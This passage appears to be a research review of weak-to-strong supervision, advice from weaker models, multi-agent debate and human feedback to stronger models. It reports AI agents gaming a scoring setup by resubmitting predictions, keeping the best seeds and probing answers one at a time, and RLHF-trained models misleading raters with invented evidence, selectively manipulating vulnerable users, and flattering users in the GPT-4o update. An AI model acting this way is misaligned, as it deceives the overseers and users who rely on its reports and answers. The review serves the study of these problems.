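The filter needs clean labels, though they can come from a related task. It worked across multiple-choice benchmarks but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Li and Cai proved that a supervisor's value cannot be determined from unlabelled data, which suggests that some clean labels are hard to avoid. The main comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of training the student directly on those clean labels.

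A few clean labels from the new task itself can settle how strict the filter should be. If $n$ of the checked answers pass a given cutoff and a share $\hat{r}$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate at that cutoff is no more than

$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 200 checked answers pass the filter and 2% of them are wrong, the true error rate is below about 10.7% with 95% confidence. With 300 answers and the same 2%, the limit is about 9.1%. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the limit at 10% in one test, the filter kept 16% of the weak labels.

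### Elicitation or learning

The Qwen student in the table had a PGR of 0.78 before it saw a single weak label, because it already outscored its supervisor by almost 27 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the untrained student:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{untrained student}}$$

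The choice of measure matters most for the OLMo student with random weak labels. Training raised its accuracy by less than one point, and its recovery was 0.12, but its PGR was high, at 0.83.

Recovery leaves out what the student could already do, but the rest of the gain may still be elicitation. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on their own answers. OLMo2-1B scored 43.1% before this training, 49.0% after training on a random selection of its own answers, mistakes included, and only 49.6% after training on correct labels. A model can't learn new facts from its own answers, so nearly all of this gain must be elicitation. The model may have just adapted to the format of the questions and answers.

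Burns and colleagues found other signs that the knowledge was already in the strong models. For their largest models, putting five solved examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training on a whole dataset of correct labels. Training on weak labels also made the right answer easier to find inside the student. A linear classifier trained on clean labels to read the answer from the student's internal state was right 72% of the time before the student had any task training and 78% after the student had trained on weak labels. Training the whole student on clean labels gave 82%.

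To look for learning in the narrower sense, Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. They assumed the copy could do everything the student could do on its own. When the supervisor got a question wrong and the copy got it right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge it gained from the supervisor.

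The 42.2% probably overestimates how much the student learned from the supervisor. Two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions, and with only two possible answers, a student that guesses will often be right where the copy was wrong.

The possible gain from this kind of learning was also small. These are the average accuracies:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
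| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right | 89.2% |

Correct labels added 11.2 points to the untrained student's accuracy. Everything that the supervisor knew and the copy didn't would have added another 2.9.

The "weak" supervisors here had already trained on clean labels for each task, and when the students' training began, the supervisors were on average more accurate than the students. The students overtook them, but part of the students' improvement was ordinary learning from a more accurate model.

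### Methods found by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gives the full account of the agents that Anthropic assigned to raise PGR. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each started from a different research direction. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, used labels from a model with half a billion parameters to learn which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

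The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their test results. Some trained a model many times with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring version. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out which answer was correct.

For a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to tasks the agents had not used to develop them. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging maths solutions and 0.47 at judging code, where its PGR was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at judging code. It depended heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

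Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This alone gave a PGR of 0.68.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each label:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it prefers one.
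2. For each pair of replies, note how confident the supervisor is, how strong and how stable the student's preference is, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how often the supervisor is right on pairs with these characteristics. Without clean labels, this means finding the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the student's preferences.
4. Combine the student's preference with the supervisor's label, giving the label more weight where the supervisor seems more reliable.
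5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then repeat the estimates with the trained student's predictions, twice in all.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on pairs like this (odds of 1.5 to 1), the odds on A fall to 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, and the student trains on a 73% probability that A is better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the odds fall to 4/9 and the probability to 31%, so the training target favors B. This rule, which is also used to weigh votes by their odds, treats the two models' errors as independent, which is doubtful for models that have learned from similar text.

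Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found more helpful. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The problem was in the first step, where the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers asked it only for a one-letter choice, and they suspect letting it reason first would have given a clearer signal.

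According to the full study, the method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 was the one with a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's own summary instead describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed in production. The trial is a reason for caution in moving from small models to large ones, but it provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

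### When the examples change

A supervisor often learns from one set of examples and then labels a different set. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with pictures that contain a misleading clue. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Only 5% of the pictures break this pattern, so a model can score well by looking at the background instead of the bird.

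When the supervisor had trained on equal numbers of typical and untypical pictures, the student gained most if its own pictures were balanced too. But when only a few of the supervisor's pictures were untypical, adding more untypical pictures to the student's set reduced the gain. This is surprising, since balanced data normally helps. The supervisor probably labelled untypical pictures badly because it had seen so few, so adding them gave the student more bad labels.

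In the linear model that Liu and colleagues analyse, if the student and supervisor represent the background very differently, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the two shares of untypical examples, so a difference of 30 percentage points does nine times as much harm as one of 10. If the difference is large enough, the student may never outperform its supervisor, however many weak labels it gets.

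Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the pictures about which it is most confident. They also soften the penalty for disagreeing with a label. If $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label, the usual penalty is $-\ln p$, and theirs is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. When the student thinks a label has only a 1% chance of being right, the usual penalty is 4.6. With $q = 0.7$ it is about 1.4, so labels that the student firmly rejects have less influence. The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. It also helped on the group of pictures that students found hardest, so the higher average did not come at that group's expense.

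Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on preferences from a different source than their training data. They used three datasets about helpful replies and three about harmless ones, collected in different ways. Each student trained on weak labels for one dataset and was tested on the other two of the same kind. The gains varied widely. One Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on one test dataset but by only 0.6 on the other.

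The paper's results are better than its title suggests. With plain training, students did better than their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets. On average, they scored 6.4 points below the ceiling in these tests, compared with 1.0 point below it on the dataset they had trained on. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of the 6.4-point shortfall to the weak labels. Students trained on correct labels had most of the same shortfall, because people's preferences in one dataset were a poor guide to their preferences in another.

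PGR was almost useless in some of these experiments because the gap it divides by was so small. One student beat its supervisor by 0.8 points and had a PGR of about 10, since training it on correct labels would have put it less than 0.1 points ahead of the supervisor.

Le and colleagues tried to preserve what the student had learned in pretraining by penalising changes to its internal state as it trained. This raised the gain from 0.6 to 4.4 points and gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. But on one new dataset, a Qwen student trained this way scored 2.6 points below its supervisor, while one given plain training roughly matched the supervisor.

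### Helping a weak judge to label better

Developers can also improve the labels before training starts. In many systems, the supervisor is a model that judges answers and rewards the good ones. These judges systematically give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

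A second opinion may help a judge notice errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and defend its solutions to a weaker judge, which decided whether each solution was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also examined a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

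| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

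The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and the last two could be due to chance. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially as the three that benefited were also the most capable.

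Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution does more damage in training than rejecting a good one, because it rewards the model for a mistake. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first comment made no measurable difference. On code, replacing the critic with a second advocate for the strong model's solutions didn't produce the same benefit, so the benefit probably came from the independent check rather than the extra argument.

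The weak judge in these experiments gets help from a stronger critic before its verdict can serve as a training label. The critic is a copy of the model under review, so it may miss whatever that model missed. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the improved labels. They also used problems with answers that a program could verify, and a judge may find it much harder to check a critic's objection to an essay or a research plan.

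## Experiments in giving strong models a weaker party's advice

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a strong critic helped a weaker judge. A weaker party can also advise a stronger model that has finished training and reads the advice in its prompt. Unlike a student in weak-to-strong training, this model can ignore the advice. Its weights don't change even if it follows it, so any gain usually lasts only as long as the conversation.

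### How a suggestion changes a model's answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve publicly downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first gave the model a problem, such as 4 × 28 + 15, without advice and recorded the probability it assigned to each of several answers. They then added a suggestion, such as 137 (the correct answer is 127), as a user's remark or a tool's output, and recorded the probabilities again.

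The results fit a simple law, at least approximately:

final log-odds = prior weight × the model's own log-odds + push from the advice

In symbols, let $v$ be the suggested answer and $y$ another answer. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before the advice and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. With prior weight $\beta$ and push $t$,

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = \beta\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + t$$

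A rational receiver has a prior weight of 1, because new evidence is no reason to forget what one already knew. Suppose the model starts out considering 127 twenty times as likely as 137, so its log-odds on 137 are −3, and the advice gives 137 a push of 2:

| Prior weight | Final log-odds on 137 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | Keeps 127, at odds of 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.4 | −1.2 + 2 = 0.8 | Switches to 137, at odds of 2.2 to 1 |

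The advice and the model's initial knowledge are the same in both rows. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models tested on arithmetic, and it was below 1 in every other subject where Kawada and Kellis measured it. These models therefore gave too little weight to their own knowledge, whereas people in advice experiments usually stay close to their first estimate.

The right size for the push depends on the source. If the source is right with probability $r$, and a share $\nu$ of its mistakes on this question would be this particular wrong answer, a rational receiver uses

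$$t = \log\frac{r}{1-r} - \log \nu$$

A source that is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being right. If one in five of its mistakes would be 137, its suggestion of 137 should multiply the odds on that answer by 9 × 5, or 45. If only one in a hundred of its mistakes would be 137, the factor is 9 × 100, or 900. With only two possible answers, $\nu$ is 1 and the formula gives the same weight as the rule for weighing votes.

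The measured pushes ranged from 7 to 36. Even a push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which is reasonable for a reliable source but far too much for a weak one.

Models also responded to how the prompt described the source of the advice. They adopted more wrong answers from a tool than from a user, and gave their own knowledge less weight when the suggestion came from a tool. When it came from a user, models typically accepted a wrong answer about 18 percentage points more often if the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is". A weak adviser can therefore gain influence just by claiming to have used a calculator.

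Models were most likely to accept a wrong answer from an adviser when it was one they tended to give anyway. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers that were about as far from the truth. All nine models tested on arithmetic showed this pattern, though for some the difference was much smaller. If two advisers are equally accurate, the one whose errors correlate more with the model's own is therefore more likely to mislead it.

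### When the same advice helps or harms

Whether advice is worth having depends on how well the model does without it. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy alone, $P^+$ its accuracy after correct advice and $P^-$ its accuracy after wrong advice. An adviser who is right with probability $r$ helps if

$$r > \frac{G-P^-}{P^+-P^-}$$

as long as correct advice leads to better answers than wrong advice. Here is an example with invented figures:

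| Problems | Accuracy alone | After correct advice | After wrong advice | Adviser must be right more than | Accuracy with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the model | 30% | 90% | 20% | 14% | 62% |
| Easy for the model | 80% | 95% | 30% | 77% | 69% |

The same adviser more than doubles accuracy on the hard problems and lowers it by 11 points on the easy ones.

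The real figures show the same reversal. On arithmetic problems that models almost never solved alone, even a wrong suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% if it was close to the right answer, perhaps because it showed roughly how large the answer should be. On problems that models alone got right 76% of the time, a similar suggestion cut accuracy to 22%. For most models, wrong suggestions began to do harm once the model's accuracy without help reached a threshold between 16% and 47%.

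Kawada and Kellis calculate what this means for an adviser that is right 80% of the time and close the rest of the time. The best policy is to consult it only on problems where it helps. Compared with that policy, always consulting it lowers accuracy by up to 9.5 points, and never consulting it lowers accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Always consulting it is therefore the better of the two simple rules, but 80% is high for an adviser that is supposed to be weaker. The researchers also chose the suggestions themselves, so the experiments show how models respond to advice but not how good a real weaker party's advice would be.

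### Adopting answers that the model would reject

The third of the four steps in learning from a weaker party is telling good input from bad. Many of these models could do this when asked to, but did not use the ability when they answered.

The clearest evidence comes from logic problems in which a model must satisfy a list of conditions at once, such as "A or B" and "C or not A". Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When the prompt contained a proposed solution that broke at least one condition, the twelve models adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

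The twelve models then judged the same proposals in separate conversations, with room to work through them. Eleven rejected at least 90% of the proposals. Yet all twelve had earlier adopted nearly every proposal they now rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected all the proposals after adopting all of them.

This check used only invalid proposals, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. But in another test, which asked about individual conditions and included both valid and invalid cases, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most could tell the difference, though some not very well.

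One likely reason is that the models did little checking before answering. On science problems where they could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working, ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which sometimes wrote much more, adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short and 21% when it was long. Larger commercial models that reason at length by default might therefore do better, but this study did not include any.

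Lack of effort may not be the whole explanation. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 has to end in 7, so a wrong suggestion of 138 is easier to rule out than a wrong suggestion of 137. A simple classifier could tell with 84% accuracy, from Llama-3.1-8B's internal state, whether a suggestion had the right last digit, but changing that part of the state had almost no effect on the model's answer. The same change did affect Gemma-4-E4B's answer, although the information was slightly harder to read from its state. So a model can contain the information that would expose a bad suggestion without using it.

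### Teams of models and their best member

When several models discuss a question, the strongest one has to deal with advice from all the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four different models in each team. The models answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. Some teams also learned which member was the expert on each question. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

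| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

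The losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on these benchmarks apply to teams that did not know who the expert was, because they compare the second column of scores with the last one. Pappu and colleagues write in their abstract that teams lost up to 41.1% even when they knew who the expert was, which the results don't support. The losses are also measured against a team that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. No real team can do that, because some of those correct answers are lucky guesses.

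Teams that weren't told which member was the expert scored at most two points below their best single member on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below on MATH-500. Teams that were told beat their best member on four of the five. This is partly because the named expert was a member with the right answer whenever any member had it, which nobody would know outside an experiment.

The stronger evidence that teams waste expertise comes from ranking tasks. In one, four models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. One model received expert information about every item. Working alone, that model had an average error of about 15. The team's error was about 25, whether or not the expert was identified. When all four models had the information, the team's error was only 16, so discussion itself does not explain the gap.

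The transcripts suggest that the teams compromised. When the expert objected to moving an item up the list, one uninformed model proposed moving it up a little less. In the moon task and an election task, teams did worse when the uninformed models proposed more compromises and when the expert conceded more, and did better when the uninformed models deferred to the expert. A third task showed similar but weaker trends. These are correlations, and a hard case might produce both more compromise and a worse result.

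The vote also limits what the ranking tasks can show about a strong model taking advice, because even an expert that never changed its answer could lose three to one. The tasks used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. An automatically optimised prompt, which told the others to copy the expert exactly, cut the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, still worse than the expert's 13.6. But because the groups tended to compromise, a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

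### Changing right answers to wrong ones

In a debate, each model reads the others' reasoning and can then revise its answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. A team of two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 2.2 points on common-sense questions, 2.0 on general knowledge and 0.4 on school mathematics. Each loss is small enough to be due to chance. But across the experiments, when models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling them that they would be scored on correctness did not help.

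Debate made some mixed teams more accurate. It raised the general knowledge accuracy of a team of one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama-3.1-8B and one Mistral-7B from 57.8% to 63.4%, still far below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini, the strongest member, scored alone.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, got much better results with puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. On the smallest puzzles, debate raised the teams' accuracy from 17% to 69%. Part of this gain may have come from a stronger model that could break ties, but the individual models also improved, from 35% to 77%. The debaters went through a puzzle one character at a time, so they did more reasoning than in their first attempt. It is hard to tell how much the other models contributed without a comparison in which one model works through the puzzle alone in the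 same way.

The puzzles also have answers that a model can check by logic, which should help a correct minority, as it does in human groups. Yet most models followed a wrong majority. Strength helps a model resist bad advice, but two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, still ended up with the right answer in only 34% and 30% of such cases. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

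A weaker partner can also influence how a strong model works. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same maze but hid a different half of the map from each. The stronger model could not ignore the weaker one, because it needed the other half of the map and the two had to agree on every move.

The score was roughly the share of the route that the pair completed. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. In an example where GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's looser format and planned only the next move.

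One opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weak models that then continued alone. When o3 joined a pair of weak models later, it helped less the longer they had been talking. Grok-3-mini kept its scores high with weaker partners, and in one exchange it questioned a partner's mistaken objection until the partner corrected itself.

### Good feedback that models don't use

Models can also fail to correct their mistakes when given advice. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt a problem, gave it comments from a second model that could see the correct answer, and let it try again. Even the strongest models, including Claude 3.7, solved fewer problems than they could have with full use of the comments.

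This may be compatible with the finding that models adopt almost any answer in their prompt, though the two seem to conflict. Copying an answer takes no reasoning, but a comment about a mistake helps only if the model can redo the work. A model may therefore copy a weaker party's wrong answers and still get little from its good criticism.

Models do not always accept answers either. On word problems, Kawada and Kellis found that Llama-3.3-70B adopted the suggested answer in 33% of trials and gave its own in 29%. For Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, the figures were 45% and 26%. But Llama-3.3-70B adopted nearly every invalid solution to the logic problems, so how a model treats advice on one subject does not reliably predict how it will treat advice on another.

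### Critiques from a weaker model

If copying answers is the danger, a weaker party might help more by giving only criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could just point out a missing condition or a special case to check.

On 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, the weak model Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.0% and the strong model Qwen3-8B scored 71.7%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong one scored 75.0%. That is an increase from 43 problems solved to 45, which could easily be luck.

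The other two tests were larger, with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 as the strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter version as the critic. In the last three columns, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and a question counts as solved if any attempt was right. For the "worst" critiques, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and used it to revise all 16 attempts.

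| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, no critique | 16 attempts, with critiques | 16 attempts, "worst" critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

On instruction-following, even the "worst" critiques produced about four fifths of the gain. The model may have benefited mainly from rereading the instructions, regardless of what the critic wrote. On science questions, the "worst" critiques produced no gain, which suggests that the critique's content mattered there.

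This comparison is less strict than it sounds. For some questions, no critique had turned a right answer wrong, so the "worst" critique was presumably an ordinary one. A better test would have been to ask the strong model to revise its answer with no critique. Jin and colleagues don't report one, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weaker model.

They also tried to make the benefit last. Each round of their training method has five steps:

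1. The strong model answers each training question eight times.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in its prompt.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model trains without seeing the critiques. Its target is the probability that it would give to each next word if it could see them.

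The next round uses new answers from the updated model, so the critic can respond to the model's current mistakes. After training, the strong model works without the critic. Of the experiments here that put a weaker party's input in a strong model's prompt, this is the only one that tests whether the strong model still performs better once the weaker party is gone.

On instruction-following, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and ended training at that level. On 121 science questions the model had not trained on, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The researchers identified these peaks on the same questions they used to report results, so the final scores are a fairer measure. On science, the final gain was only about one point.

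The filter in step 4 requires knowing which revised answers are correct. This limits the method's use on questions that nobody can grade, which is the situation Jin and colleagues hope to address. The critiques may also have been unnecessary, because someone who can recognise correct answers could train the model on its own correct answers without a critic. The paper does not compare the two approaches.

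### Training a small model to advise a large one

Developers can train the weaker model to give better advice instead of changing the strong one. This is useful when the strong model is commercial and they cannot change its weights. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on multi-step tasks that require software tools. Before each of the strong model's responses, Qwen3-8B reads the conversation so far and either writes advice or writes nothing.

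The basic training rewards the adviser when the large model completes a task. This reward doesn't show which piece of advice helped, so the researchers added a second signal. After a task that did not go perfectly, another model reviews the attempt and proposes better advice for particular moments.

Not all of these corrections are worth teaching to the small model. Suppose the large model is good at searching for flights but sometimes guesses the passenger's ID number when it books one. Advice to look up the number would prevent a failure, while more detailed advice about searching would make no difference. Learning both corrections could do harm, because training the small model on the useless one also affects the advice it gives in other situations.

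To choose among the corrections, the method compares how well the small model can predict the large one's actual response with and without the advice it gave. If the advice makes a big difference to the prediction, it probably mattered, and the adviser trains on the correction. It also trains on corrections for moments when it stayed silent and should have spoken. These are the average scores on one of the two test sets, BFCL-v3:

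| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A copy of the large model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rewards only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards and a random choice of corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards and selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The untrained adviser slightly lowered the scores, as expected from a weaker model with nothing special to offer. After training, it gave better advice than a copy of the model it was advising. It had learned where Gemini and Claude each tend to go wrong and what to tell them, though it had presumably not become better than either at the tasks themselves.

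This knowledge came from task rewards, which depend on an automatic check of whether the large model succeeded. The large models themselves learned nothing. As in the critique experiments, the weaker party was useful because something more reliable had already separated its good input from its bad.

Some of what the adviser learned was specific to the model it trained with. An adviser trained with Gemini also helped Claude, and vice versa, but each model gained more from an adviser trained with it. Without further training, the advisers also raised average scores on four other sets of tasks, by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude.

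## Human input to models that outperform the people giving it

The small adviser learned what to say from an automatic check of whether the large model had succeeded. Most requests to AI assistants have no such check, so developers use people's ratings instead. People sometimes approve answers that contain mistakes.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Imagine a model that gets half of a set of hard questions right. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, but they would approve 70% of the wrong ones if each came with a confident explanation. RLHF rewards approval, so here is what different lessons would earn the model:

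| What the model learns | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% |
| To answer ten more questions in every hundred correctly | 60% | 66% |
| To defend its wrong answers confidently | 50% | 80% |

The last lesson earns the most, and the model can learn it without solving anything new.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this pattern in real training. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long reading passages or solved programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Some models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. Others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person was likely to try.

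The models were much weaker than today's, and judges might have caught more of the errors if they had been given an hour. But most raters and users spend only a few minutes on an answer, so the time limit was fairly realistic.

Later in 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reported more selective behaviour in models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

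### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour agreeable replies. The company believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

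Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The tests and the trial agreed partly because both missed flattery. None of OpenAI's release tests measured it, and the users in the trial were the people being flattered. The testers had only a vague impression to offer, but their errors were probably less correlated with those of the tests and the trial, so their impression was more useful than it seemed.

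### Corrections from users

A developer can see from a thumbs-down that something went wrong, but not what. Users often give more detail in conversation, for example by pointing out that a program deletes the wrong files. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such comments help.

The researchers first took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant one error in each, in four different ways. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model then wrote feedback on the error, as a user might. For a second test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from real conversations. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer once with the feedback and once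 without it. An AI judge then decided whether each revision had fixed the issue.

In a separate test, the judge saw the question and both revisions, but not the feedback, and was asked to choose the better one. The last column below covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the issue and the other did not, so the judge should always have preferred the revision made with feedback.

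| Errors and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The planted errors give the firmer evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. But the model that planted the errors also gave the feedback on them, so the feedback was more reliable than a real user's would be.

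In the real conversations, "fixed" means only that the revision dealt with the user's complaint. This measure favors a model that has read the complaint, and it counts giving in to a mistaken user as a success, so the flattering version of GPT-4o might have scored very well.

The AI judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 real cases that the annotators could assess. The gains from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are therefore rough estimates, although the results for the planted errors were in the same direction.

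The judge's bad choices are harder to dismiss, because they also occurred with planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges badly on the questions it can't correct alone. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the planted error without help, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed feedback.

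User feedback adds most where a model has a blind spot, but an AI judge is likely to have the same blind spot. A developer who uses the judge to decide whether feedback is worth having will then discount correct feedback because the judge fails to recognize why it is correct.

### Steering a model through small choices

A user can correct a finished program only if they notice what is wrong with it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, put the human input before the work begins:

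1. The user makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
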